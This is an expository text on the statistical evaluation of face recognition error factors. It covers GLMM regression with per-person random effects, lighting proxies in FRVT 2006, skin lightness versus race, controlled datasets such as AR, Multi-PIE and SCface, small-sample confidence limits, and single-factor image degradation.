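Here "profile" and "blurred" equal 1 if the pair has that property and 0 if it doesn't. With this coding, the grand mean, μ, is the log-odds for a sharp frontal pair. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the effects of the two factors, and the interaction, β₁₂, is the extra change when a pair is both profile and blurred. The last term, u(person), raises or lowers the log-odds for every pair involving a given person. A continuous factor such as yaw enters as its measured value, and its coefficient is the change in log-odds per degree.

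In the first invented benchmark, blur alone caused the errors. In either pose, the matcher accepted 98% of sharp pairs and 80% of blurred pairs, which are log-odds of 3.9 and 1.4. A regression on that benchmark that ignored differences between people would therefore give μ = 3.9, a blur effect of −2.5, and zero for both pose and the interaction.

### Why each person needs a term

Data from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a NIST competition, show why the last term is necessary. Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* compared 16 images of each person with 8 other images of the same person, which gives 128 genuine pairs per person. With 351 people and three algorithms, this produced 134,760 outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would treat these outcomes as independent, although they come from only 351 faces.

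The GLMM treats u as a *random effect*. It assumes u follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates the spread of that distribution together with the other coefficients. If a typical person has an acceptance rate of 95%, someone with u = −1 has a rate of 87% and someone with u = +1 has a rate of 98%. Because sex and ethnicity vary only between people, the margins of error for their estimated effects then reflect the number of people. Lighting varies from one picture of a person to the next, so the model can estimate its effect largely by comparing different image pairs of the same person.

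Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013), in *Introduction to Face Recognition and Evaluation of Algorithm Performance*, found that these differences between people were the main source of variation in verification when an algorithm performed well. Givens, Beveridge and colleagues, in *Using a generalized linear mixed model to study the configuration space*, had already found them to be a dominant source for an early algorithm.

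A random effect cannot separate a factor's effect from a person's effect when the factor occurs in only one person. In the Grand Challenge data, only one person wore glasses in pictures taken under controlled lighting, and only in some of them. The team deleted all 384 outcomes for this person. If the algorithms had often failed on the pictures with glasses, the team could not have determined whether the glasses or the face was responsible.

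The random effect also changes what the other coefficients mean. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance under frontal light are 4 for half of the people and 1 for the other half, and side light lowers everyone's log-odds by 2.3. The overall acceptance rate then falls from 86% to 53%, a drop of only 1.7 in log-odds. A GLMM would estimate a drop of 2.3 and an ordinary logistic regression a drop of 1.7, even though nothing is confounded. Coefficients from the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable.

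### The 2006 vendor test

In NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2006 (FRVT 2006), recognition was much harder outside the studio. At an FMR of 0.1%, the best FNMR was 0.8% on well-controlled images. When algorithms compared a controlled portrait with a picture taken in a hallway or outdoors, the better algorithms had FNMRs of 12% to 38%.

*Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2008) combined the scores of three top algorithms and used a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to estimate how the chance of accepting a genuine pair, two images of the same person, varied with several factors. These included sex, race, glasses, face size and whether the setting was indoors or outdoors.

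A model of this kind needs interactions, because an average effect can hide them. With invented coefficients, let μ = 2.2 for men indoors, and add 0.3 for women, −1.5 for outdoor pictures and a further −0.6 for women outdoors. The acceptance rates are then:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 90% | 92% |
| Outdoors | 67% | 60% |

The log-odds of correct recognition are 0.3 higher for women than for men indoors and 0.3 lower outdoors, so the average difference is zero. If a table listed only average effects, sex would appear to make no difference in either setting.

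In a large enough test, nearly every effect is statistically significant. With 100,000 independent pairs, half of which have some property, a difference of about 0.37 percentage points between the two halves would pass the usual significance test if the rate is around 90%. An analyst should therefore also decide how large an effect must be to matter, relative to the matcher's own error rate. An increase of half a percentage point means little for an algorithm that rejects 12% of genuine pairs, but it would more than double the errors of a current matcher with an FNMR of 0.3%.

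The coefficients describe only the matcher they were estimated for. *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2009) found that, in the Grand Challenge data, almost no factor affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree. Changes in the factors moved the verification rate by more than the difference between the two best algorithms. There was also evidence that systems worked best when the picture on file showed the person smiling, which would be useful in practice if it held elsewhere.

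Coefficients also depend on the threshold. In *Repeated Measures GLMM Estimation of Subject-Related and False Positive Threshold Effects*, Givens (2005) repeated a verification experiment at seven false match rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The effect of changing the false match rate interacted significantly with age, sex and whether the person had bangs. A regression at a loose threshold may therefore misestimate the size of an effect at the stricter threshold of a border gate.

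### How edge density stood in for lighting

The most important practical finding of the 2008 study concerned edge density, the average strength of the boundaries between light and dark across the face. Eric Krotkov had proposed it in 1989 as a measure of focus, since blur softens edges. In FRVT 2006, high edge density in the hallway or outdoor picture predicted failure, and the strength of the effect depended on the size of the face, the setting and the algorithm. In one FRVT 2006 case reported by Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2010), the estimated verification rate changed from about 0.15 to 0.85 with edge density.

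The 2008 paper suggested that edge density "likely relates to focus". Oddly, this implied that the algorithms did worse on sharper pictures. The explanation was also of little use to photographers, who have no direct way to reduce the edge density of a face.

Looking through the images, the researchers noticed that many with high edge density were taken outdoors in harsh light. Recognition often seemed to fail when direct sun lit the face from one side. Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2010) built separate measures of lighting and focus in *Quantifying How Lighting and Focus Affect Face Recognition Performance*.

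The lighting measure used the CMU PIE collection, in which 68 people appear under 24 arrangements of lights:

1. Average the 68 faces under each arrangement, which removes most of what is individual and leaves 24 pictures of a generic face.
2. Approximate a new photograph as a mixture of these 24 pictures, and find the direction of light that contributes most.
3. Multiply its contribution by a weight that is positive for frontal light and negative for side light.

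On the resulting scale, 0.05 means frontal light and −0.18 means very strong side light.

The new focus measure used only the strongest edges in the face, because a sharp picture has some very steep edges even in soft light. It measured them in the direction of greatest blur, so that it also registered motion blur. The team checked it on 54 images chosen to range from poor to good focus. Its rankings largely matched the team's own rankings by eye, while those based on edge density did not.

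They then compared *nested models*, in which a larger model contains every term of a smaller one. The baseline included sex, race, face size and glasses. They added edge density and setting to it, first separately and then together. If one factor improves the baseline but adds nothing once the other is present, the other already carries its information.

To judge a model, the team used it to predict whether the algorithms would accept each pair, and counted the wrong predictions of success and of failure.

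| Factors compared | Models, from best to worst predictions |
|---|---|
| Lighting and setting | Both; lighting; setting; neither |
| Lighting and edge density | Both, almost equal to lighting; edge density; neither |
| Focus and edge density | Both; edge density; focus; neither |
| Lighting and focus | Both, almost equal to lighting; focus; neither |

Once the model included lighting, edge density and focus added nothing. The team then added an interaction between lighting and focus, in case focus helped in some kinds of light and hurt in others, so that its effects cancelled out. They still found no evidence that focus mattered.

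Without lighting in the model, better focus was associated with easier recognition and higher edge density with harder recognition. Both effects essentially disappeared when the model included lighting. Edge density had been a *proxy*, a factor that predicts errors because it varies along with something else that causes them. Side light casts hard shadows across a face, and the edges of those shadows increase edge density. The effect of lighting stayed almost the same whether the model also included focus or edge density. The estimated verification rate was about 0.95 in frontal light and 0.65 in very strong side light.

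The result on focus applies only to the range of focus in these pictures, and Bhatta and colleagues found much lower genuine scores when they blurred mugshots heavily. Lighting may be a partial proxy for conditions the model left out, such as expression, since strong sun from one side also makes people squint. Setting still improved the predictions slightly after lighting was included, so outdoor pictures were probably difficult for some other reason as well.

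### One coefficient, different losses

Going from 0.95 to 0.65 lowers the log-odds from 2.9 to 0.6, a change of about −2.3. The model applies this change to everyone, but the loss in percentage points depends on how easy the person was to recognize originally.

| Verification rate, frontal light | Log-odds | Log-odds after −2.3 | Rate, strong side light | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.09 | 41 |
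| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 8 |

In each row, the odds of rejection rise about tenfold, because e to the power 2.3 is about 10. When errors are rare, the FNMR also rises almost tenfold. For the person who starts at 0.99, it goes from 1% to about 9%. The statement "side light raises the FNMR by 30 percentage points" is therefore true only for people who start near 0.95. A report should give the coefficient and the predicted rates for at least two starting points.

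Whether two factors seem to interact also depends on the choice of scale. In the invented benchmark missing its blurred profile faces, pose raised the true FNMR from 2% to 8% for sharp pairs and from 20% to 26% for blurred pairs. Pose adds 6 percentage points in both cases, so there is no interaction on that scale. In log-odds, pose adds 1.4 for sharp pairs and 0.3 for blurred pairs, so a GLMM would need an interaction term to fit these rates. A reader told that two factors "interact" therefore needs to know which scale the analyst used.

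### Factors that occur together, and factors left out

Regression has the same difficulty with empty cells as any other method. If two factors have a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²),

known as the *variance inflation factor*. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression with two factors and approximate for a GLMM.) At r = 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero, because the data contain only the sum of the two effects.

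The handheld videos in the Point and Shoot Challenge come close to this. Lee, Phillips and colleagues (2014) explain in *Identifying Face Quality and Factor Measures for Video* that the Nexus phone filmed only the people tossing a ball in the hallway, and no other handheld camera filmed there. No regression on those videos can therefore separate the phone's effect from the hallway's. The collection also has videos of all six environments from a Panasonic camera on a tripod, which an analyst can use to compare environments with the camera held constant. Lee and colleagues ranked nine factors by their effect on verification, and environment came first and camera second for all three algorithms. Some of the effect they attribute to the camera may come from the environments where each camera filmed.

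Leaving out a factor causes bias that more data won't remove. In a simple linear regression,

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the missing factor × difference in how common it is).

In the first invented benchmark, the true effect of pose was zero and blur added 18 points to the FNMR. Blur occurred in 90% of profile pairs and 10% of frontal pairs. Without blur labels, the estimated effect of pose is 0 + 18 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 14.4 points, which equals the gap between 18.2% and 3.8% in the table.

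### Explaining group differences with image characteristics

Atzori and colleagues (2022) used regression to look for explanations beyond sex and ethnicity. For each person in their test set, they calculated the FNMR from 6 genuine pairs and the FMR from 50 impostor pairs, at the threshold where the two rates were equal overall. They fitted a linear regression of each rate on 20 characteristics, including age, facial hair, make-up, glasses, head angles, blur and smiling.

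For the FMR, smiling and glasses had significant coefficients with all five networks in the main results. Lip make-up, head roll, exposure and a covered mouth were significant with only some of them. When the team looked at one characteristic at a time, make-up and facial hair stood out, but facial hair was not significant in the regression. Beards may still matter, because the regression also included sex, and nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so the data may not be enough to separate the two effects.

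Atzori and colleagues used one row per person, so they needed no random effect, but this design makes some effects hard to find. Each row held the average or most common value across that person's photographs. Their yaw scale runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so someone photographed once at 60 degrees to the left and once at 60 degrees to the right has an average yaw of zero, the same as someone who always faced the camera. Those two photographs would be very difficult to compare, but the regression doesn't include the pose difference that makes them so. Averaging removes the difference between the two images in a pair, which is often what matters for pose and ageing. The team obtained conflicting results on a second dataset, VGGFace2.

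Significant coefficients for smiling and glasses also don't measure how much of a gap between groups these characteristics explain. To find out, an analyst can fit one model with group membership alone and another that adds the characteristics, then see how much the group coefficient shrinks. If a characteristic is a mediator, the second model estimates a direct effect. Geradts made this kind of comparison, with a random effect for person, and most of the ancestry effect remained.

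Even the remaining effect may have a cause that the model left out. The synthetic face generator made people in some groups look too much alike. Geradts had to remove 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Groups with more uniform faces also tended to have higher FMRs, and with a second generator, the differences in reliability between groups were about half as large. The regression had no term for this uniformity, so it would attribute the effect of uniformity to ancestry.

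### Race and skin lightness

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) fitted a separate regression for each of 148 combinations of camera and matcher, using data from tests that the US Department of Homeland Security ran with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. They modelled the genuine similarity score and started with eight factors: sex, eyewear, race, eye colour, handedness, age, height and the measured lightness of facial skin. A selection procedure then removed factors that improved the fit too little to justify another term.

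The procedure kept skin lightness in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model that kept race also kept skin lightness. Race seems to have been mostly a proxy for skin lightness. Skin lightness may in turn be a proxy for how well a camera exposes dark and light skin, because its influence depended on the camera in the group's earlier study of 11 cameras with one matcher.

When two factors are correlated, the selection procedure tends to keep the one measured more precisely and drop the other, even if both have an effect. Small changes in the data can also change which factors are selected. These problems become more likely as the number of candidates grows, and 50 factors allow 1,225 two-way interactions and 230,300 four-way ones. An analyst should refit the model on random samples of people, check how often each factor is selected, and test the final model's predictions on people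 whose data were not used to fit it.

Sex stayed in 46% of the models when the reference images came from earlier days, but in fewer than half as many when they came from the same day. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that the effect of sex comes from differences in how people's appearance changes over time. Using same-day images should not reduce the effect so much if women's faces were simply harder to match.

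These percentages are shares of models and do not measure the size of an effect. The same is true of the percentages in the department's 2023 report, which used data up to 2021. According to Biometric Update, people with darker skin had lower genuine scores in 57% of the report's models, and eyewear caused problems in 96%. Eyewear was therefore the more consistent problem, though not necessarily the larger one for any particular matcher.

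### From a coefficient to a faulty component

At the same test facility, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) used regression to study failures that occur before matching. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, they tested two photo kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers. System A failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and System B of 44. Because each person used each kiosk once, the team could use logistic regression without a random effect. The selected model for System B included skin lightness, glasses, head coverings and age, but not race, sex or height.

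The team suspected System B's face detector, an old method from the free software library OpenCV. They ran OpenCV's version on the pictures from System A, where it missed 8.4% of the faces, and fitted the regression again:

log-odds of a miss = −4.00 − 1.00 × L + 1.46 × head covering + 2.00 × glasses,

where L is skin lightness in standard deviations from the average. The darkest-skinned volunteer had L = −2.87. Without glasses or a head covering, this gives −4.00 + 2.87 = −1.13, a predicted miss rate of 24%. The lightest-skinned volunteer had L = 1.89, which gives −5.89, or 0.3%.

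The 24% has a standard error of eight percentage points, because few volunteers were near that end of the range. Predictions for combinations of factors can be even less reliable. For someone with the darkest skin, glasses and a head covering, the formula gives log-odds of −1.13 + 1.46 + 2.00 = 2.33, a miss rate of 91%. Only 79 volunteers wore head coverings and 195 wore glasses, so few, if any, can have had all three properties (the paper's table of counts has the "yes" and "no" columns swapped, as its failure rates show). Cook and colleagues also left out interactions to avoid fitting chance patterns, so the 91% depends on the assumption that the three effects add up in log-odds.

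A small model was justified because the OpenCV detector missed about 52 faces. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per coefficient, so 52 failures are enough to estimate about five coefficients. An analyst with 30 failed genuine pairs, the number expected from 10,000 genuine pairs at an FNMR of 0.3%, could estimate about three.

The regression showed which people System B was likely to fail, but badly exposed pictures or an overly strict quality check could have produced a similar pattern. The evidence against the detector came from running a different one on the same pictures. OpenCV's old method missed about 52 faces in the System A pictures, while a newer neural network detector missed none.

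## Photographing the same people with one condition changed

Regression has to untangle conditions that already occur together in the photographs. A researcher who takes the photographs can keep the conditions apart from the start:

1. Photograph each person from the front with a neutral expression, and enrol that picture as the reference.
2. On another occasion, photograph the same person with one thing changed, such as a pair of sunglasses or a lamp on the left.
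3. On that occasion, also take a control picture with nothing changed.
4. Compare all the new pictures with the reference at one threshold, and see how much the FNMR of each condition exceeds that of the control.

When the same people appear in every condition, fixed traits such as face shape cannot explain a difference between conditions. An analyst can also count the people who fail in only one condition. Suppose a matcher rejects pictures of eight people screaming but accepts their control pictures, and nobody shows the opposite pattern. If screaming made no difference, the chance that all eight would fail in the same condition, whichever it was, would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%.

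The reference picture is neutral so that the two pictures don't share the condition under test. If a man wore the same sunglasses in both, a matcher might accept the pair because of the sunglasses. The results therefore apply only to comparisons with a neutral picture, and don't show how well a matcher compares two profile views.

Researchers need to control the camera as carefully as the person. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001), in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, pointed out that the organizers of the US Facial Recognition Vendor Test of 2000 had tested pose by asking people to turn their heads, and that people often changed expression as they did so. In the lighting tests, the cameras' exposure and contrast had changed along with the light. Gross and colleagues tested the best program from that evaluation, FaceIt, on 68 people photographed in one room with 21 flashes firing in turn. It identified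 everyone when the room lights were on and 91% when they were off. They concluded that camera adjustments had caused most of the errors blamed on lighting. That is plausible, but the vendor test had compared indoor mugshots with outdoor pictures, and sunlight differs from a flash in other ways too.

### AR, Multi-PIE and SCface

The Computer Vision Center in Barcelona created the AR collection in 1998. Each person posed for the same 13 pictures in two sessions, two weeks apart. Four show expressions (neutral, smile, anger and scream), and three show a neutral face lit from the left, the right or both sides. In the other six, the person wears sunglasses or a scarf over the lower face, in ordinary light or with a lamp on one side. According to NIST's *Biometric Database*, a catalogue of such collections, people could choose their own clothing, make-up and hairstyles, so these could change between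 sessions.

Copies of AR differ in size. NIST lists 126 people and more than 4,000 images, while *ARFACE Dataset*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, describes a version with 136 people and 3,312 images.

*Multi-PIE* (Gross, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) controls pose by using many cameras, so nobody has to turn. The room had 13 cameras at head height, 15 degrees apart, and two mounted higher, like surveillance cameras. Each person sat in a chair adjusted to the right height. Every camera took 20 pictures in 0.7 seconds, one with each of 18 flashes and one in room light before and after them. In each shot, all the views therefore show the same expression under the same light, and the person had almost no time to move between shots.

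The team recorded four sessions over six months, and 129 of the 337 people came to all of them. Surprise and squint appear only in the second session, disgust only in the third, and scream only in the fourth. Comparing a scream with a neutral face from the first session therefore also means comparing images taken months apart. The team recorded neutral faces in every session, including one before and one after the scream, and these can serve as controls.

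SCface, which varies distance, has 4,160 images of 130 people, taken indoors by surveillance cameras from 4.2, 2.6 and 1 metres, along with good mugshots. According to *Exploiting Multiple Representations* (2025), the cameras hung slightly above head height, and each camera photographed each person once at each distance. This avoids the problem with the Point and Shoot videos, where one phone filmed only in the hallway.

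### Results for four networks and one older method

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues used all three collections to test four neural networks and the best method from their earlier study. That method, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), dates from before deep learning became dominant and uses hand-designed image features. For each set of tests, they chose one threshold that gave an FMR of 0.1% on a separate group of people. The table shows the networks' FNMRs.

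| Test | ArcFace-100 | Zoo-AttentionNet | Idiap-Resnet50 | Facenet-Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, face partly covered or lighting changed | about 1% or less | about 1% or less | about 1% | 29% with sunglasses |
| Multi-PIE, scream | about 1% | about 1% | 12.3% | 49% |
| Multi-PIE, 45° | 0% | about 6% | about 6% | about 35% |
| Multi-PIE, 90° | about 35% | about 100% | about 60% | – |
| SCface, 1 m | 0% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 20.9% |
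| SCface, 4.2 m | 65% or 69% | about 65% | over 90% | over 90% |

ISV did much worse than the newer networks. It rejected 59% of the screaming faces and more than 40% of faces turned by only 30 degrees.

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues were surprised that ArcFace had practically solved occlusion and expression, because its training did not specifically target either, although the training photographs included some of both. They considered large head angles and low resolution the main remaining problems.

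The paper gives two figures for ArcFace on the farthest SCface images, 65% in the results and 69% in the conclusion. The difference matters little, because with 43 people the margin of error could be as large as 14 percentage points.

It is also unclear how many reference pictures the team used in the Multi-PIE tests. The paper mentions five neutral frontal pictures per person, but Idiap's *Multipie Dataset*, which documents the same tests, lists one, from the first session. The 64 people used to set the threshold and the 65 in the test add up to 129, the number who came to every session, and each of those people has exactly five neutral recordings. Enrolling all five would give every test picture a reference from the same day, while enrolling only the first would make the test harder by leaving weeks or months between the reference and the test picture.

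### When alignment changes along with pose

Changing a condition can affect how software aligns a face, and the resulting errors then look like a direct effect of the condition on recognition. In the 2001 tests on AR, FaceIt identified 81% of people wearing a scarf but only 10% of people wearing sunglasses. A simpler method, linear discriminant analysis, identified 44% with scarves and 45% with sunglasses. FaceIt seems to have relied heavily on the eyes, but it may have failed to locate them behind dark glasses before it compared any faces. It had to find the face itself, whereas Gross and colleagues had marked the eyes and nose by hand for the simpler method.

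De Freitas Pereira and colleagues avoided that problem by using hand-marked landmarks, but they still had to align the Multi-PIE pictures by both eyes up to 45 degrees and by one eye and the corner of the mouth beyond that. Zoo-AttentionNet's FNMR jumps from about 6% to about 100% exactly where the alignment method changes.

The switch also changes the size of the face in the network's input. Aligning by the eyes scales each face so that the eyes are 36 pixels apart. At 45 degrees, the eyes appear about 71% as far apart as they do from the front (the cosine of 45 degrees), so this scaling enlarges the face by about 41%. The vertical distance between eye and mouth barely changes as the head turns, so aligning by eye and mouth avoids this enlargement. The face therefore abruptly becomes smaller between 45 and 60 degrees, as well as turning further.

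The team suspected alignment because they could not find out how the developers of ArcFace and AttentionNet had aligned profile faces, and had to choose the landmark positions by trial and error. Only Idiap-Resnet50 and Facenet-Sandberg, the two networks whose profile alignment the team knew, avoided an abrupt drop in accuracy between 45 and 60 degrees. The team expected better alignment to improve AttentionNet's results. It might improve ArcFace's too, so ArcFace's 35% in full profile may overstate the effect of pose.

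But alignment alone cannot explain AttentionNet's near-total failure, because ArcFace and Idiap-Resnet50 used the same landmark positions and did not fail as badly. AttentionNet may be more sensitive to unfamiliar alignment, or it may have learned less about side views.

One way to find out would be to align the 45-degree pictures, where both eyes are still visible, once by the two eyes and once by an eye and the mouth, and run both versions through AttentionNet. If using the eye and mouth raised the FNMR from 6% to nearly 100%, alignment would be the cause. If the FNMR stayed near 6%, the larger head angle would be the more likely explanation. Trying a range of alignments would also show how sensitive each network is to alignment. The University of Zurich has proposed a similar student project, with different rotations, scales and shifts of the same face.

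Multi-PIE's full-profile views also come from a different make of camera than its frontal views. Gross and colleagues used Sony cameras for 11 of the 15 positions and Panasonic cameras for the other four. An older version of Idiap's *Multipie Dataset* lists the angle of each camera at head height, and the two Panasonics at that height took the views at −90 and 90 degrees. Since no Panasonic took a frontal view, the collection cannot be used to separate the effect of the camera from that of full profile. The camera effect is probably small, because the team adjusted the colours to make the pictures look alike, and errors were already rising in the Sony pictures at smaller angles.

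### What changes with distance

In SCface, every test picture comes from a different camera than the reference and has much lower quality. The pictures taken at 1 metre are a useful control for these differences. ArcFace rejected none of them, so the change of camera alone was not enough to make it fail. Facenet-Sandberg rejected 20.9% of them, so distance does not explain all of its errors at 4.2 metres.

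The same cameras took the pictures at every distance, so a difference between cameras cannot explain why far pictures fail more often than close ones. But the choice of camera may matter more at long range. An average of 65% could combine one camera that works fairly well with others that almost always fail. Reporting the FNMR for each camera at each distance would show whether this happens, though each figure would be based on only 43 pictures.

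Distance affects recognition by changing the picture. The farthest faces, at 4.2 metres, are about 20 pixels high. Since apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, the same faces would be about 32 pixels high at 2.6 metres and 84 at 1 metre. A camera with a longer lens would capture more pixels of each face at 4.2 metres, so "ArcFace fails at 4.2 metres" holds only for cameras like these. "ArcFace fails on faces 20 pixels high" is more useful to someone choosing a camera, but it may still be wrong, because focus, noise and compression can also damage a small face more than a large one. Researchers can test these effects separately by degrading good photographs on a computer.

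The viewing angle also changes with distance. A camera 40 centimetres above eye level looks down at about 22 degrees on a person 1 metre away, but only about 5 degrees on someone 4.2 metres away. The steeper angle should make faces in the close pictures harder to recognise, so it cannot explain the failures at long range. If anything, it makes the effect of resolution look smaller than it is.

### What 43 people can show

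De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested 43 people in AR, 43 in SCface and 65 in Multi-PIE. With samples this small, the true FNMR could be fairly high even if the measured FNMR is 0%.

Suppose a matcher would reject a share p of all people in some condition. The chance that it accepts n independent people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 43 people:

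(1 − p)⁴³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) = 6.7%.

The 3/N limit recommended earlier for conditions with no false matches, known as the *rule of three*, is a shortcut for this calculation. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here it gives 3/43, or 7.0%. ArcFace's 0% at 45 degrees, with 65 people, is consistent with a true error rate of up to 4.6%. An error rate of 0.3% is typical for a leading matcher on good frontal photographs, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,000 people without a failure.

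Extra pictures of the same people help less than extra people. The SCface error rates at 1 metre match whole numbers of failures in 215 pictures, five for each of the 43 people. Three failures make 1.4%, 10 make 4.7% and 45 make 20.9%. ArcFace's 0% puts an upper limit on its true error rate, somewhere between 1.4%, if the 215 outcomes were independent, and 7%, if each person's five pictures always succeeded or failed together.

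The AR result therefore doesn't prove that occlusion is solved. A matcher with a true FNMR of 5% would still accept all 43 people about 11% of the time. NIST's mask tests found about that FNMR for the best algorithms, at a much stricter threshold.

Small groups also make thresholds unreliable. The older Idiap page reports the average of FNMR and FMR for several networks, with a separate threshold for each test. The control test changes nothing except the recording session. Two networks of the same design, trained on different photographs, gave these results:

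| What changes, besides the session | Trained on CASIA-WebFace | Trained on MS-Celeb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighting | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Expression | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 13.1% | 5.2% |

The left-hand network behaves as expected. The right-hand one seems to do worst when nothing has changed, even though the other tests also include the control pictures. The likely reason is the threshold. This network's control error was only 3.1% on the people used to set the threshold, so the threshold did not work as well on other people.

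Conclusions about large effects are much more reliable. ArcFace's 35% error rate in full profile has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 47% if the 65 people count as independent trials. Even the lower end is far above the 4.6% limit for faces at 45 degrees. Idiap-Resnet50's 12.3% error rate for screaming faces corresponds to 8 of 65 people, with an interval of 6% to 22%. That is enough to show a problem, but not to measure its size well.

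### Which results still hold in 2025 and 2026

Error rates on profile views are probably lower now. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that current methods often exceed 99% accuracy when comparing frontal with profile faces in the Celebrities in Frontal-Profile dataset. The usual test on that dataset sets the threshold differently, so this result doesn't imply an FNMR of 1% on Multi-PIE. But the best current networks clearly don't fail almost completely beyond 45 degrees, the way AttentionNet did. Paravision's large improvement on profile views in 2025 shows that developers were still reducing these errors.

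Low resolution remains difficult. On TinyFace, a benchmark of very small faces, the best methods in the survey rank the right person first in 75% to 76% of searches. On surveillance video from another benchmark, IJB-S, the best result was about 73%. Compact networks for phones do worse, with *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reporting 46% to 50% on TinyFace for its four versions. These searches use no threshold, so the results cannot replace the 65% or 69% from SCface, but they support the finding that very small faces cause many errors. Researchers still use SCface, for example in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026), where it represents the blur, compression and camera noise of real surveillance.

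The low error rates for occlusion and expression probably still hold for pictures like those in AR and Multi-PIE. Tests on these datasets are now too easy and too small to distinguish good matchers from one another.

### The cost in realism

Participants in these collections acted out the conditions. Before each Multi-PIE recording, Gross and colleagues showed them example pictures of the expressions to make. Someone who squints on request may look different from someone squinting into the sun, who is also likely to have harsh shadows across the face.

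The participants were also a narrow group. In Multi-PIE, 70% were men, the average age was 28, and only 3%, or about ten people, were African-American. A test group with the same mix would have included about two African-Americans. The results for pose and expression could be very different for older or darker-skinned people without the averages showing it.

The tests also leave out most combinations of conditions. AR includes sunglasses with side lighting, but it has no pictures of blurred, half-turned faces with sunglasses, which a street camera could easily record. The error rates for each condition alone do not show how often a matcher would fail on such a picture.

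De Freitas Pereira and colleagues also ran a search test on the unconstrained photographs of IJB-C. ArcFace found the right person in about 90% of searches when it could always return its best candidate, but in about 35% with a threshold that let only 0.1% of searches for unknown people return a match. The gap between the 35% result and ArcFace's near-perfect results on AR does not measure the effect of combining conditions, because the threshold and the face alignment changed along with the photographs. The database contained 1,170 people, so a 0.1% error rate per search requires an FMR of roughly one in a million per comparison, about a thousand times stricter than in the AR test. The team also had to align the IJB-C faces with automatic landmarks.

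## Degrading one property of an image by computer

Even in controlled photography, several properties of an image can change together. A computer can take a good photograph and change just one of them, which is called a *single-factor perturbation*:

1. Take a benchmark pair and record its similarity score.
2. Alter one property of one image, for instance by blurring it slightly, and leave the other image alone.
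3. Score the pair again and compare the result with the original score.
4. Repeat at increasing strengths for every pair, including the impostor pairs.
5. Apply one threshold throughout, and plot the FNMR and the FMR against the strength.

Suppose a genuine pair shows a woman from the front at age 30 and in half-profile at 40. The pair's similarity score falls from 0.62 to 0.48 after the computer blurs one picture. The blur caused the whole drop of 0.14, because the pose, ages and lighting are the same in both comparisons. In a mixed benchmark, the blurred photographs may also be the ones in profile. Here the computer applies every strength of blur to every pair, so blur cannot occur more often with one pose than with another, and nobody has to label the poses.

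The analyst also has to choose whether to degrade the original photograph or the aligned face. Degrading the photograph can disrupt face detection and alignment as well as the network, while degrading the aligned face tests only the network. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, aligned the LFW faces before degrading them, then tested 19 open networks and three commercial services that had to find the faces themselves. With Gaussian noise, a service from Aliyun returned no result for 90% of the samples but judged 99.2% of the rest correctly. It therefore failed mainly at finding faces, although the samples it accepted were probably the least noisy.

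### Four networks and seven kinds of damage

Grm and colleagues trained four network designs (AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet) from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs, so differences in training data cannot explain differences between the networks. They tested the networks on LFW's 6,000 standard pairs of images, which are divided into ten groups called folds. Half of the pairs show the same person. They degraded one image in each pair.

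In the table, x is a pixel value between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and "clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 255 become 255.

| Property | What the computer does | Strengths tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving a neighbour at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) | σ from 2 to 20 pixels |
| JPEG compression | Saves the image at a lower quality setting | Quality from 40 down to 1 |
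| Gaussian noise | clip(x + n), where n is random with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ from 20 to 200 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns a pixel black with probability p/2 and white with probability p/2 | p from 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Brightness | clip(b × x) | b from 1.5 to 9 |
| Contrast | c × (x − m) + m, where m is the middle of the range | c from 0.79 down to 0.03 |
| Missing region | Sets every pixel in the region to 0 | Mouth, nose, eyes, or the wider area around the eyes |

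Blur, both kinds of noise, high brightness and missing eye regions reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy stayed well above 90% even after the computer had removed more than 60% of the contrast. JPEG compression had little effect until the lowest quality, where each block of 8 × 8 pixels becomes a single colour. Of the missing regions, the area around the eyes mattered most for accuracy, followed by the eyes themselves, the nose and the mouth.

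No network was best under every condition. VGG-Face was the most robust to noise and the most accurate on undamaged photographs, but it performed worse than SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet when the eyes or nose were missing. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive to blur and noise but the least sensitive to missing regions. The paper's brightness rankings are unreliable because VGG-Face is first at every level in the results section but worst in the conclusion.

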